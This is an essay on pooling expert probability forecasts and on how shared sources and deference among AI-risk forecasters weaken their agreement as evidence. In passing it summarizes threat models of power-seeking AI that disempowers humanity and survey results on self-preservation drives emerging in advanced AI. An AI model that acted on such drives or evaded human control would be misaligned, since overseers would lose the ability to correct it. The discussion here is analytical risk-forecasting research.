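Researchers can estimate δ and λ from the forecasts themselves, because well-informed people tend to give probabilities far from 50% and people with similar information tend to give similar probabilities. Satopää and colleagues tried this on the second year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They used forecasts from 44 superforecasters on 123 questions about world events, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date. The average probability had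 a Brier score of 0.132, averaging log-odds or probits gave 0.128, and the model gave 0.123, which is 7% better than the plain average and 4% better than the other two. This is a modest gain from a simple demonstration, but it didn't require the outcomes of any earlier questions.

Two of the model's assumptions make it risky to use on a survey about catastrophe. First, it assumes that forecasters disagree only because they have different information. If some of them answer carelessly, the model counts the resulting scatter as separate evidence and extremizes too much. It would treat answers from 0% to 70% from AI researchers as a sign of a lot of private information. Second, it assumes a prior of 50%, although only 23 of the 123 events (19%) happened. If 19% is a better prior for such questions, an average forecast of 30% is evidence for the event and should move up, but the model moves it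 down.

The model explains why teams of superforecasters need little or no extremizing. Members know a lot and share it, so each member's forecast is already close to what the whole team's evidence supports. Satopää and colleagues say extremizing should help more when there are many knowledgeable forecasters from different backgrounds, and less when forecasters collaborate, share resources or face a difficult problem.

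### Two reasons why averages are too cautious

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) use a simpler formula that multiplies the log-odds of an average by a constant, a. This is the log-odds rule with a prior of 50% and a in place of n\*. They were surprised that values of a above 1 improved forecasts of international events, and they offered two explanations.

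Random error pulls an average probability toward 50%, because estimates near 0 or 1 have more room to err toward the middle than toward the extreme. Suppose the best possible estimate is 90%, and two forecasters are each wrong by 2 in log-odds, one too high and the other too low. Their estimates are 98.5% and 55%, which average 77%, even though the errors cancel in log-odds. Using the median or averaging log-odds mostly avoids this problem. The choice matters a lot when most answers are low, as with the AI researchers, whose mean was more than three times their median.

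The other explanation is that forecasters know they are missing information. Someone whose few facts all suggest an event will happen should still give a moderate probability, because facts they haven't seen may suggest otherwise. The group as a whole has more of the facts, so its combined forecast should be more confident than the individual ones. Forecasters' caution affects medians and averages of log-odds as well as the mean probability.

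Baron and colleagues tested the formula on 80 questions with two possible answers from the tournament's first year. They split the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise and looked for the value of *a* that gave the lowest Brier score.

| Forecasters | Combined by | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
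| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The adjustment lowered the Brier scores by between 9% and 29%. The means needed a larger adjustment than the medians, and the less expert forecasters needed a larger one than the more expert forecasters, as the two explanations predict. After the adjustment, the less expert group was slightly more accurate than the more expert group.

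These gains may be slightly overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose each value of a using the same questions they used to measure the improvement. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on a forecasting forum, warns more generally that extremizing gives the analyst an extra number to choose. The danger is small when there are 80 resolved questions and only one number to choose, but nothing constrains the choice when no questions have been resolved.

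Applying the tournament's adjustment to a catastrophe survey would be a bigger mistake. With the values of a for medians, a median of 5% would become between 0.1% and 0.5%. It falls only because the formula assumes a prior of 50%, and there is no good reason to think that people's shared background knowledge puts the chance of human extinction at 50%. With a prior of 1%, the same values of a would raise 5% to between 16% and 32%.

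### Averaging separate and identical evidence

*The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) gives the best direct comparison of separate and identical evidence. It starts from a theorem about judges whose estimates are independent of one another, given whether the statement is true or false. As the number of judges grows, almost every statement with an average estimate above 50% turns out to be true and almost every one below 50% turns out to be false, even if the averages stay moderate. Judges with identical information don't have this advantage, because averaging can only remove their random error.

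Ariely and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 60 Swedish students to 120 questions about countries, such as which of two capitals is further north. The average correlation between two students' estimates for true statements was 0.40, so their estimates were not independent. Even so, averaging raised the share of statements placed on the correct side of 50% from 82% for individual students to 90% for averages of six and 95% for the average of all 60. The Brier score fell from 0.174 to 0.142.

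The average forecast of all 60 students was also far too cautious. The penalty for miscalibration, one component of the Brier score, rose from 0.009 for individuals to 0.056 for the whole group. Averaging alone improved the score by 0.032. Perfect extremizing would have removed the miscalibration penalty and cut the group's score further, from 0.142 to about 0.086.

In another dataset, people with the same training used the same bone-density figures to estimate the probability that a skeleton was male. Averaging up to 20 people's estimates produced probabilities closer to the correct ones, and the miscalibration penalty never exceeded 0.001. Extremizing those averages would have made them worse.

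In a new experiment, 64 people compared the populations of US cities. Two people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.57, and individuals were clearly overconfident. Averaging all 64 gave nearly perfect calibration, apparently because averaging made the estimates less extreme, which offset the individuals' overconfidence. Each person also judged the same statements more than once. Averaging one person's two estimates barely changed the Brier score, from 0.252 to 0.250, while averaging two people's estimates reduced it to 0.234.

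Ariely and colleagues advise decision makers to treat an event's probability as considerably more extreme than the experts' average estimate if the experts' sources overlap only a little, and as roughly equal to that average if they overlap a lot. Their evidence comes mostly from general-knowledge questions in which half the statements were true, so 50% was the natural prior. They also suggest that averaging log-odds may be substantially better than averaging probabilities when all the events are rare, but they didn't test this.

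### When to move toward the prior

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022), in *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that extremizing should mean moving away from the prior, not from 50%. Their preprint, *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), gives the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%. The paper also examines when a decision maker should do the opposite, called anti-extremizing, and move the average probability toward the prior.

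The right combined probability can be well below the average of the experts' probabilities, even when their evidence is entirely separate. Suppose the prior is 10%, one expert says 40% and another says 2%. The average is 21%, but in log-odds the two experts moved almost equally far from the prior in opposite directions. Their evidence nearly cancels out, and adding both shifts to the prior's log-odds gives 11%. Averaging the probabilities gives much more influence to the expert who said 40%, because a probability can rise much further from 10% than it can fall.

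Evidence that all the experts have seen, but the decision maker hasn't, can also move the combined probability from above the experts' average to below it. If the prior is 10% and two experts say 10% and 60%, their average is 35%. The log-odds rule gives 60% if their evidence is separate, but only 32% if ρ = 0.8.

How far to extremize also depends on the kind of evidence. In one of the preprint's models, experts learn how often something happens by observing past cases. Suppose every frequency is equally likely at first, so the prior is 50%. If two experts each observe two cases, and the event happened in both, each should say 75%. If they saw different cases, the combined probability is 83%, whereas the log-odds rule would give 90%. The log-odds rule goes too far because experts can learn the frequency of the event from past cases, but not what will happen next time. With enough experts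 the group would know the frequency exactly, but if it were 70%, the right forecast would still be 70%. Evidence about how often laboratories have leaked pathogens is of this kind, so however many experts study it, they could not justify a probability close to 0 or 1 unless the true frequency was too.

Lichtendahl and colleagues report that their methods were more accurate than existing ones on two public datasets, one of mortgage defaults and one of defective used cars. The forecasts came from statistical and machine-learning models, not people, and there were many past outcomes for estimating how far to move the combined probability and in which direction.

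Overconfidence is another reason to move toward the prior. Kahn's full rule multiplies n\* by a calibration coefficient, κ, which is 1 for calibrated experts and below 1 for experts who update too far on their evidence. If κ = 0.5 and n\* = 1.5, the decision maker should go only three-quarters of the way from the prior to the experts' average in log-odds. If the prior is 1% and every expert says 5%, the combined probability is 3.4%. Baron and colleagues found sets of forecasts for which the best value of a was below 1, presumably because the original judgments were much too extreme.

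Forecasters of elections or mortgage defaults can estimate κ from their track records, but people who estimate the risk of human extinction can't. A plausible amount of overconfidence would cancel the whole adjustment. For example, if n\* = 2 and κ = 0.5, and every member of a group says 5%, the combined probability should stay at 5%, whatever the group's prior.

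## Does agreement count when people rely on the same sources?

The log-odds rule counts shared evidence once, however many experts have seen it. It doesn't settle how to treat people who heard the same argument, thought about it and agreed, which philosophers have debated for decades. Some say that a person who simply adopts someone else's belief adds nothing to the case for it, while others say that a borrowed opinion can still count. These philosophers mostly discuss yes-or-no questions, such as whether a defendant is guilty, where it is easy to tell when people agree.

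### Jurors who all see the same evidence

The debate builds on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors vote independently and each has the same chance of being right, above 50%, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the jury grows. For example, if each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a jury of 11 and 98% in a jury of 101.

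The usual version of the theorem assumes that jurors are independent, meaning that someone who already knows the truth can learn nothing about one juror's vote from another's. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this assumption is false for courtrooms and for many expert panels. Jurors hear the same witnesses, and the law usually forbids them to use any other evidence. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit would conclude that the evidence must be misleading, and would expect the eleventh juror to acquit too.

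In their model, the truth affects the jurors' votes only through the evidence. An ideal observer would interpret that evidence as well as anyone could, but could still be wrong, for example if the wind had blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Each juror has a better than even chance of voting as the ideal observer would, and the jurors' mistakes in interpreting the evidence are independent.

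Let t be the probability that the evidence points to the truth, and m the probability that the majority votes as the ideal observer would. The majority is then right with probability

tm + (1 − t)(1 − m)

The second term covers cases in which the jury misreads misleading evidence and so reaches the truth by accident. As the jury grows, m approaches 1 and the expression approaches t. Suppose the evidence is misleading one time in five, and each juror interprets it correctly 60% of the time. One juror is then right 56% of the time. The figure rises to 65% for a jury of 11 and 79% for a jury of 101, but it can't exceed 80% for a jury of any size.

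The model also limits how confident an outsider can be after the vote. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start. With Condorcet's independent jurors, each right 60% of the time, a margin of eight votes for "guilty" makes guilt more than 95% likely. If the jurors share evidence that misleads one time in five, guilt never becomes more than 80% likely, even if ten million jurors all vote "guilty". In a very large jury, a unanimous vote is hardly more informative than a 60–40 split, because the split already shows how the ideal observer would read the evidence.

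### Holding every common cause fixed

Dietrich and Spiekermann note in *Jury Theorems* that shared evidence is only one thing that can make votes dependent. An uncomfortably hot courtroom, for example, could make all the jurors less careful. Votes become independent only once everything that influences more than one voter is held fixed. They call these shared influences, together with the truth, the decision problem.

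Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that votes are independent and that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. For a single decision problem, the first assumption is plausible but the second is not. Jurors may be right in most cases, but not in most of those where an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera. Across all the problems a jury might face, it is plausible that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, but not that their votes are independent.

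Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume only that voters tend to be competent. Some problems may fool most people, but problems on which 70% of voters would be right must be at least as common as problems on which only 30% would be, and the same goes for any other two percentages that add up to 100. Under this assumption, larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability levels off below certainty, at essentially the proportion of problems on which an individual is more likely to be right than wrong.

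This broader model suits experts with similar training better, because it treats a fallacy that appeals to most people as another common cause. Dietrich and List assume that each juror probably interprets any given evidence correctly, so in their model a large jury can be misled by bad evidence but not by a tempting fallacy. Shared causes of this kind also do more damage than occasional copying. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, a jury whose members sometimes copy an opinion leader can still become almost certain to be right as it grows, provided they copy rarely enough. Voters who are right 60% of the time on their own would have to copy less than one time in six.

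Unusually strong agreement can be a warning sign. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent advisers would visibly disagree. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will be in the minority about 61% of the time. Advisers who make similar mistakes can be unanimous and wrong more often than independent ones. If a group agrees more than its members' accuracy and the easiness of the questions can explain, its members are probably not independent.

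### The guru's followers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how someone with no knowledge of a field should choose between experts who disagree. He uses the example of a guru to show that counting the experts on each side can mislead. The guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so each is exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing by asking them.

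Goldman supports this with Bayes' rule. Once someone has taken account of the leader's belief in a claim, a follower's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(follower agrees, if the leader believes the claim and it is true) / P(follower agrees, if the leader believes the claim and it is false)

A blind follower always agrees with the leader, whether the leader is right or wrong. The ratio of the probabilities of agreement in those two cases is therefore 1/1, and the follower's agreement doesn't change the odds that the leader is right. The same may be true of a follower who sometimes disagrees. Someone who copies the leader 80% of the time, regardless of whether the leader is right, has a ratio of 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

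Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 50%, and a leader who is right 80% of the time endorses it, which raises the probability to 80%. A follower would agree with the leader 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. That is a ratio of 1.5, so the follower's agreement raises the probability from 80% to 86%. If the second person were instead an expert who is also right 80% of the time but has entirely separate evidence, their agreement would raise it to 94%.

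Goldman describes two ways a person's agreement can have a ratio above 1. The person may have separate evidence, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who runs another experiment. Or they may listen to the leader's reasons, think of objections the leader never considered, and agree only after finding good answers to them. Under his argument, agreement can therefore still count when people share a source. He thinks people can often presume that scientists are partly independent because scientists criticise each other's work. He also concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

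Researchers have measured the errors of economists, epidemic modellers and technical experts, and found that these experts were mostly far from independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may presume experts are independent, and simply count them, if there is no evidence to the contrary. There is now a good deal of such evidence for experts in the same field.

### Choosing whom to trust, and checking what they say

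Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is "not in general true". He says the formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and finds Goldman's examples unconvincing. The algebra is hard to dispute for a follower whose ratio is 1, but people who depend on a leader may not usually have that ratio, because they may have chosen their leader well or may be able to recognise some of the leader's mistakes.

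Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that even people who depend completely on others can add support by agreeing with them. She distinguishes parroting from autonomous dependence, in which a person assesses how reliable the source is, watches for reasons to doubt it and checks what it says against their existing beliefs. She agrees that a parrot's opinion adds nothing, but she thinks this is because parroting is irrational, so no special rule about dependence is needed to explain it. Barnett (2017), in *Belief dependence*, discusses her argument while defending the view that agreement adds nothing if it was certain in advance.

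Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, opposes the view that an expert's word should replace a person's own reasons. The main argument for that view, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is that if an authority is right more often than you are, you will make more mistakes by sometimes overruling it than by always deferring. Lackey replies that people who always defer cannot reject an obvious falsehood. If they treat their pastor as a moral authority, and the pastor tells them that women are morally inferior to men, they have already set aside all the evidence against that claim.

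Raz's policy can be best for an individual, but it makes that individual's agreement useless as evidence to anyone who already knows the authority's view. People who can still reject an authority's false claims may be wrong more often, because they will sometimes reject true ones too, but their agreement has some value as evidence.

Barnett agrees with Lackey that critical followers count, but shows that a rule about dependence is still necessary. Suppose there are two ways to tell a chicken's sex, by its head movements or by its strut. Both are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. One person uses the head movements and says a chicken is female, while millions of others use the strut and say it is male. The two answers are equally likely to be right. None of these people are irrational, and they may all have learned their method without copying anyone, but everyone who uses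 the strut was bound to give the same answer.

Barnett judges agreement by how likely people were to agree before anyone knew their answers. In his example, Chad copies Beth's answers in a logic exam. Beth is right five times out of six, and if she makes a mistake, Chad has a 50% chance of noticing and correcting it. If he never changes a correct answer, his agreement raises the probability that the answer is right from 83% to 91%. If a classmate as reliable as Beth worked alone and gave the same answer, the probability would rise to 96%. Agreement can count for even more if two people have complementary skills and so rarely make the same mistake.

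Unpredictability alone isn't enough to make agreement count. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and gives the opposite of Beth's answer if he rolls a six. Otherwise he copies her. Nobody can be sure whether he will agree with her, but someone who has already seen Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six.

Skillfully choosing whom to follow is different from checking an answer. If Chad decides that Beth is reliable and copies her exam answer without checking it, his agreement shows that he trusts her. Barnett points out that the evidence here is Chad's assessment of Beth. An outsider who already knew that assessment would learn nothing more from Chad's answer.

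This limits how much skilled followers can add. Suppose one forecaster is right 90% of the time on evenly balanced yes-or-no questions and another is right 60% of the time, but an outsider doesn't know which is which. To the outsider, a prediction from either one has a 75% chance of being right. If someone who can pick the better forecaster 70% of the time follows the one who made the prediction, the chance rises to 81%. If ten such people independently follow that forecaster, it rises to almost 90%. More followers can't raise it above 90%, because they have judged the forecaster and not the prediction.

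### A checked proof and a repeated estimate

If a hundred mathematicians check the same proof and accept it, their agreement gives an outsider good reason for confidence, even though they all relied on one source. Many of them would probably have objected if the proof had been wrong. A hundred people repeating one person's estimate don't provide that reason, because they would have repeated a bad estimate just as readily.

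This works so well for a proof because everything needed to judge it is on the page, so any mistake is a mistake in reasoning. Most estimates can also be wrong because of bad evidence. Colleagues who check a calculation based on a faulty thermometer may find arithmetic mistakes, but they can't remove the error in the evidence, and neither can extra jurors in Dietrich and List's model.

People who check a claim can also make the same mistakes in reasoning. Barnett imagines a teacher who explains some topics badly, so the students all tend to get the same problems wrong, even without copying each other. A hundred mathematicians from the same school of thought might miss the same gap in a proof.

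A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that checkers always accept a sound argument. Among flawed arguments, a fraction h have flaws that none of the checkers could notice. Each checker has a chance d of noticing any other flaw, independently of the rest. If all n checkers accept the argument, the odds that it is sound are multiplied by

1 / [h + (1 − h)(1 − d)ⁿ]

As n grows, this approaches 1/h. If a tenth of flawed proofs contain a flaw that nobody could notice, unanimous acceptance by any number of mathematicians multiplies the odds that the proof is correct by at most ten. People who just repeat an estimate can't notice any of its flaws, so h is 1 and their agreement doesn't change the odds.

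Agreement also counts for less if people who object are missing from the group. Suppose a society admits only mathematicians who have accepted a certain proof. Its members may all have checked the proof carefully, but a survey of them would find unanimous support even if most mathematicians who read the proof rejected it. To interpret the members' agreement, an outsider needs to know how many people checked the proof and what the others concluded.

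### Why speculative arguments are harder to check

Each step in a proof must follow from earlier ones by accepted rules, so a checker who finds a gap can point to it, and others can usually confirm it. But speculative arguments often depend on unstated assumptions, which readers supply because they seem natural, often without noticing. The more plausible an assumption seems, the fewer people will question it, and people with the same background tend to find the same things plausible.

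Suppose someone divides the path to a disaster into five necessary steps, gives each a probability of 50% and multiplies them to get about 3%. This calculation is valid only if each figure is the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. If the first step would make each of the others 80% likely, the right answer is about 20%. Readers who checked the multiplication and found 50% plausible for each step separately would all miss this error, and so might the person who made the argument. They might also all fail to think of a route to the disaster that skips some of the steps.

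A reader who notices a doubtful assumption often can't show that it is false, and there may be no experiment or outcome that could settle the matter soon. Other readers can reasonably keep believing the argument, so the objection doesn't force the author to fix the flaw, as pointing out an error in a proof would.

Choosing the right people to trust is also harder. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who says that experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent, uncontroversial way to check who gets things right. Without one, people have to rely on things like reputation. If they all choose the same leader because of the same reputation, their choices of whom to trust are hardly more independent than their opinions.

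The next table uses the formula with invented numbers to compare the three situations. Each argument or estimate starts with a 50% chance of being sound. For the proof, 2% of flaws are impossible for anyone in the group to notice, and each checker has a 30% chance of noticing any other flaw. For the speculative argument, these figures are 50% and 10%.

| People who accept it | Checked proof | Checked speculative argument | Repeated estimate |
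|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 51% | 50% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| 100 | 98% | 67% | 50% |

Increasing the number of checkers from a hundred to ten thousand would not change these figures. A hundred people who accept a speculative argument after thinking about it provide some evidence that it is sound, but in this example they provide less evidence than three people who check a proof. Their agreement also supports the argument, not its conclusion, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion and a sound argument about probabilities can start from misleading data.

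When people rely on the same sources, their agreement counts for less, and how much less depends on how readily they would have accepted a false claim. It counts for nothing only if they would have accepted a false claim as readily as a true one. In an expert survey, the right discount therefore depends on whether the respondents read the same arguments, whether they looked for mistakes in them, whether they were capable of finding those mistakes, and whether people who rejected the arguments also answered the survey.

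n\* can be low even when such checking has worked. If the experts in a field have spent years correcting mistakes in an argument they all use, the remaining errors are mostly ones everyone missed, so n\* will be close to 1. The estimate may still be much better than one person could have produced alone.

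## What do AI and pandemic risk forecasters have in common?

Critics of catastrophe estimates often say that the people who make them have all read the same few arguments and follow the same few thinkers. Some direct evidence supports this for people who work on AI safety, but many machine-learning researchers haven't read those arguments at all. For pandemics, the best evidence comes from tracing published estimates back to the numbers they are based on.

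### Whom AI forecasters say they follow

In October 2022, for *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), Clarke and McCaffary surveyed users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites that host much of the discussion of AI risk. They asked whom respondents deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. Respondents could name themselves if they relied on their own independent impression. Ninety-one people answered.

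The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of work on AI safety and biosecurity. Each got at least twice as many mentions as anyone else. The next four were the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. Each got roughly twice as many mentions as any remaining name, or more. Giving extra points for first and second choices changed the order only a little.

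Clarke and McCaffary also grouped people whose views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's main report in one cluster, Yudkowsky and MIRI in another, and Kokotajlo in his own. Three of the five most-mentioned people are in the first cluster, so counting them as separate leaders would overstate how many independent views their followers draw on.

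This is good evidence that a few people had a lot of influence on these websites, but weaker evidence that almost everyone there deferred to someone else, since so many respondents named themselves. Some of them may have overstated their independence, though. One commenter pointed out that having your own view is "cool", and suggested reading the results as a record of whom people claim to defer to. Clarke and McCaffary add that the line between deferring and having an independent impression is vague, because nobody knows how much you have to check an assumption to make it your own. The results may also miss indirect deference, since someone who follows a little-known forecaster who follows Cotra would not be counted as one of Cotra's followers.

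The respondents were volunteers who saw a forum post, and Clarke and McCaffary say they probably don't represent the forum's users, let alone everyone who works on the subject. The survey also didn't measure how much weight people give to the person they follow, and that weight matters a lot in the one-leader model.

The biggest limitation is that the question was about timelines, not extinction. The two are related, but perhaps not closely. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential-risk work asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI that could automate over 90% of jobs. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the correlation between the year and the risk was −0.25. Timelines accounted for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates,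 so a person could take their date from Cotra and their probability of catastrophe from another source.

Nobody seems to have repeated the deference survey. The closest thing to a comparison is a comment on it, which notes that the research group Epoch gave more weight to Metaculus and the forecasting team Samotsvety, and less to Cotra. So even within this small community, different groups may defer to different forecasters.

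### Two templates

Forecasters who reject the conclusion of Cotra's report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), can still borrow the structure of its calculation. Cotra set out to estimate when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Using biology as a guide, she first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. She put the computation a human brain performs while growing up at roughly 10²⁴ operations, and the computation evolution used to produce that brain at about 10⁴¹. She spread her probability over these two "anchors" and several others, then projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow. This gave about an even chance of such a system by 2050. In August 2022, two months before the deference survey, she moved that date to around 2040.

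Cotra released her model as a spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own numbers. Two readers could reach forecasts decades apart and still share every part of the model that neither had changed, such as the projected price of computing. They would also share the assumption that computation is the right thing to measure. Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach at length in 2021, arguing that forecasts from biology had a history of failure.

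Joe Carlsmith, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, produced a similar template for the risk itself in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The paper breaks one kind of catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan, act as an agent and understand its situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
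| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Making it aligned is much harder than making a misaligned version that people still want to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This goes far enough to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

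Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and fill in their own probabilities, and their estimates differed widely even though they used the same template. The philosopher David Thorstad arrived at 0.00002% and Nate Soares of MIRI at 77% or more. When 21 superforecasters later worked through the same premises, their median was about 1%.

Forecasters who put different numbers into the same template can still share its errors. Soares objected that splitting a scenario into many uncertain steps tends to lower the final estimate. The template also leaves out some kinds of disaster by design, such as people deliberately using AI to kill, so anyone who treats the product of the steps' probabilities as the total risk from AI leaves them out too.

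The two templates also share inputs. Cotra's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain relies on an earlier report by Carlsmith, and Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise drew partly on Cotra's work on timelines. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not agreement between independent investigations.

Kauk also asked the language models to choose the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe from four options. Loss of control over AI made up 88% of their answers, competitive pressure between developers 10%, organisational failures 1%, and malicious use almost none. Loss of control may also dominate the writing the models learned from. But developers also train models to answer in certain ways, and the question's mention of disempowerment may have steered them toward loss of control.

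### A common culture, and the case for diversity

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that several overlapping communities, interested in effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the long-run future matters a great deal) and existential risk, have merged into one. Career advice and web forums bring people in, and the same people then write the forecasts, do the research and enter the prize competitions. This would explain how a few reports reached so many readers. However, the paper is an interpretation of a culture and doesn't measure how similar people's estimates are.

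In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured a related divide by mapping who writes papers with whom in AI safety and in AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as discrimination. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, and about 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two. This suggests that criticism from one field could take a long time to reach the other, but it doesn't show that AI safety is unusually closed, since researchers in most fields write mainly with others in their own field.

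The 2026 summit led to an argument about how much its attendees had in common. Their median risk estimate was 25%, and their mean was 34%. One critic called the survey an echo chamber. He said the organisers had invited people partly because they already agreed with a certain set of ideas, given them memos by some of the people most central to those ideas, polled them, and presented the result as what leaders of the field think. He guessed that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject.

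The organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that the leaders clearly held a wide range of views. Their answers did range from 5% to 95%. Another participant in the argument listed five separate schools of thought, including MIRI, the movement to pause AI, academic machine learning and people at Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented.

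The schools disagree about substantive questions, such as whether today's training methods can produce safe systems, and someone who follows Yudkowsky will make different mistakes from someone who follows Christiano. That is a reason to expect more than one effective expert in the group. But everyone who attended had already decided that existential risk was worth their time, and people who found the arguments unconvincing don't get invited. The range from 5% to 95% doesn't show how this selection affected the group as a whole.

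A similar pattern appeared in *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey of people who worked on long-term AI risk. A commenter who had been considering whether anonymity makes people give higher estimates pointed out that three previous anonymous surveys, including one from a 2008 conference, had produced notably lower estimates on roughly comparable questions. That is evidence against the anonymity explanation. It seems at least as likely that the estimates differed because the surveys went to different people.

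### What machine-learning researchers have and haven't read

Surveys of machine-learning researchers reach many people outside this community. AI Impacts has run four large ones and published the latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The table shows the median probability of a disastrous outcome and the year by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence.

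| Survey | Respondents | Median probability of disaster | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

In the first two rows, the disaster is a long-run outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and in the last two it is extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the 2022 median was the same as in 2016, although another team had found 2% with a similar question.

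More of these researchers worry about AI spreading false information than about losing control of AI. In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern over the next thirty years in AI making false information, such as deepfakes, easier to spread, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals, the scenario at the centre of Carlsmith's chain. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

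They have also been sceptical of at least one of the safety community's central arguments. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports how respondents in 2016 rated the claim that AI could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly design ever better machines. Half thought it was unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it was likely. The questionnaire may have created a little overlap, though, because it included an excerpt from computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument about the dangers of advanced AI, which some respondents may not have seen before.

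How much of the safety literature these researchers seem to know depends on how specific the question is. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), machine-learning researchers rated themselves moderately familiar with AI safety on average, but they read a very broad description of it, which included making systems "more robust" and "more trustworthy". Sixty-eight percent wanted the field to give safety more priority, compared with 47% in the 2016 survey.

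*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 people how familiar they were with particular concepts. About two-thirds of them were academics, and most of the people invited had written machine-learning papers. The table shows the percentage who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

| Concept | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
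| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence (very different goals leading to the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation) | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (giving AI the aims people would have if they were wiser) | 77% | 80% |
| Empirical risk minimization (a standard idea in machine learning) | 43% | 26% |

The row for instrumental convergence matters most, because the concept is a large part of the reason for expecting AI systems to seek power. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Most machine-learning researchers can't have reached their estimate by working through an argument whose name they don't recognize.

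However, they may know the idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Some might have worked this out for themselves, and others might have picked it up from the news or films. We can't tell these groups apart from Field's data, and only the first would add much independent evidence.

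Field found two clusters of belief. One holds that AI is a controllable tool that people can always turn off, and that its catastrophic risks are overstated. The other holds that AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives of its own. People who knew the safety concepts leaned toward the second view, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

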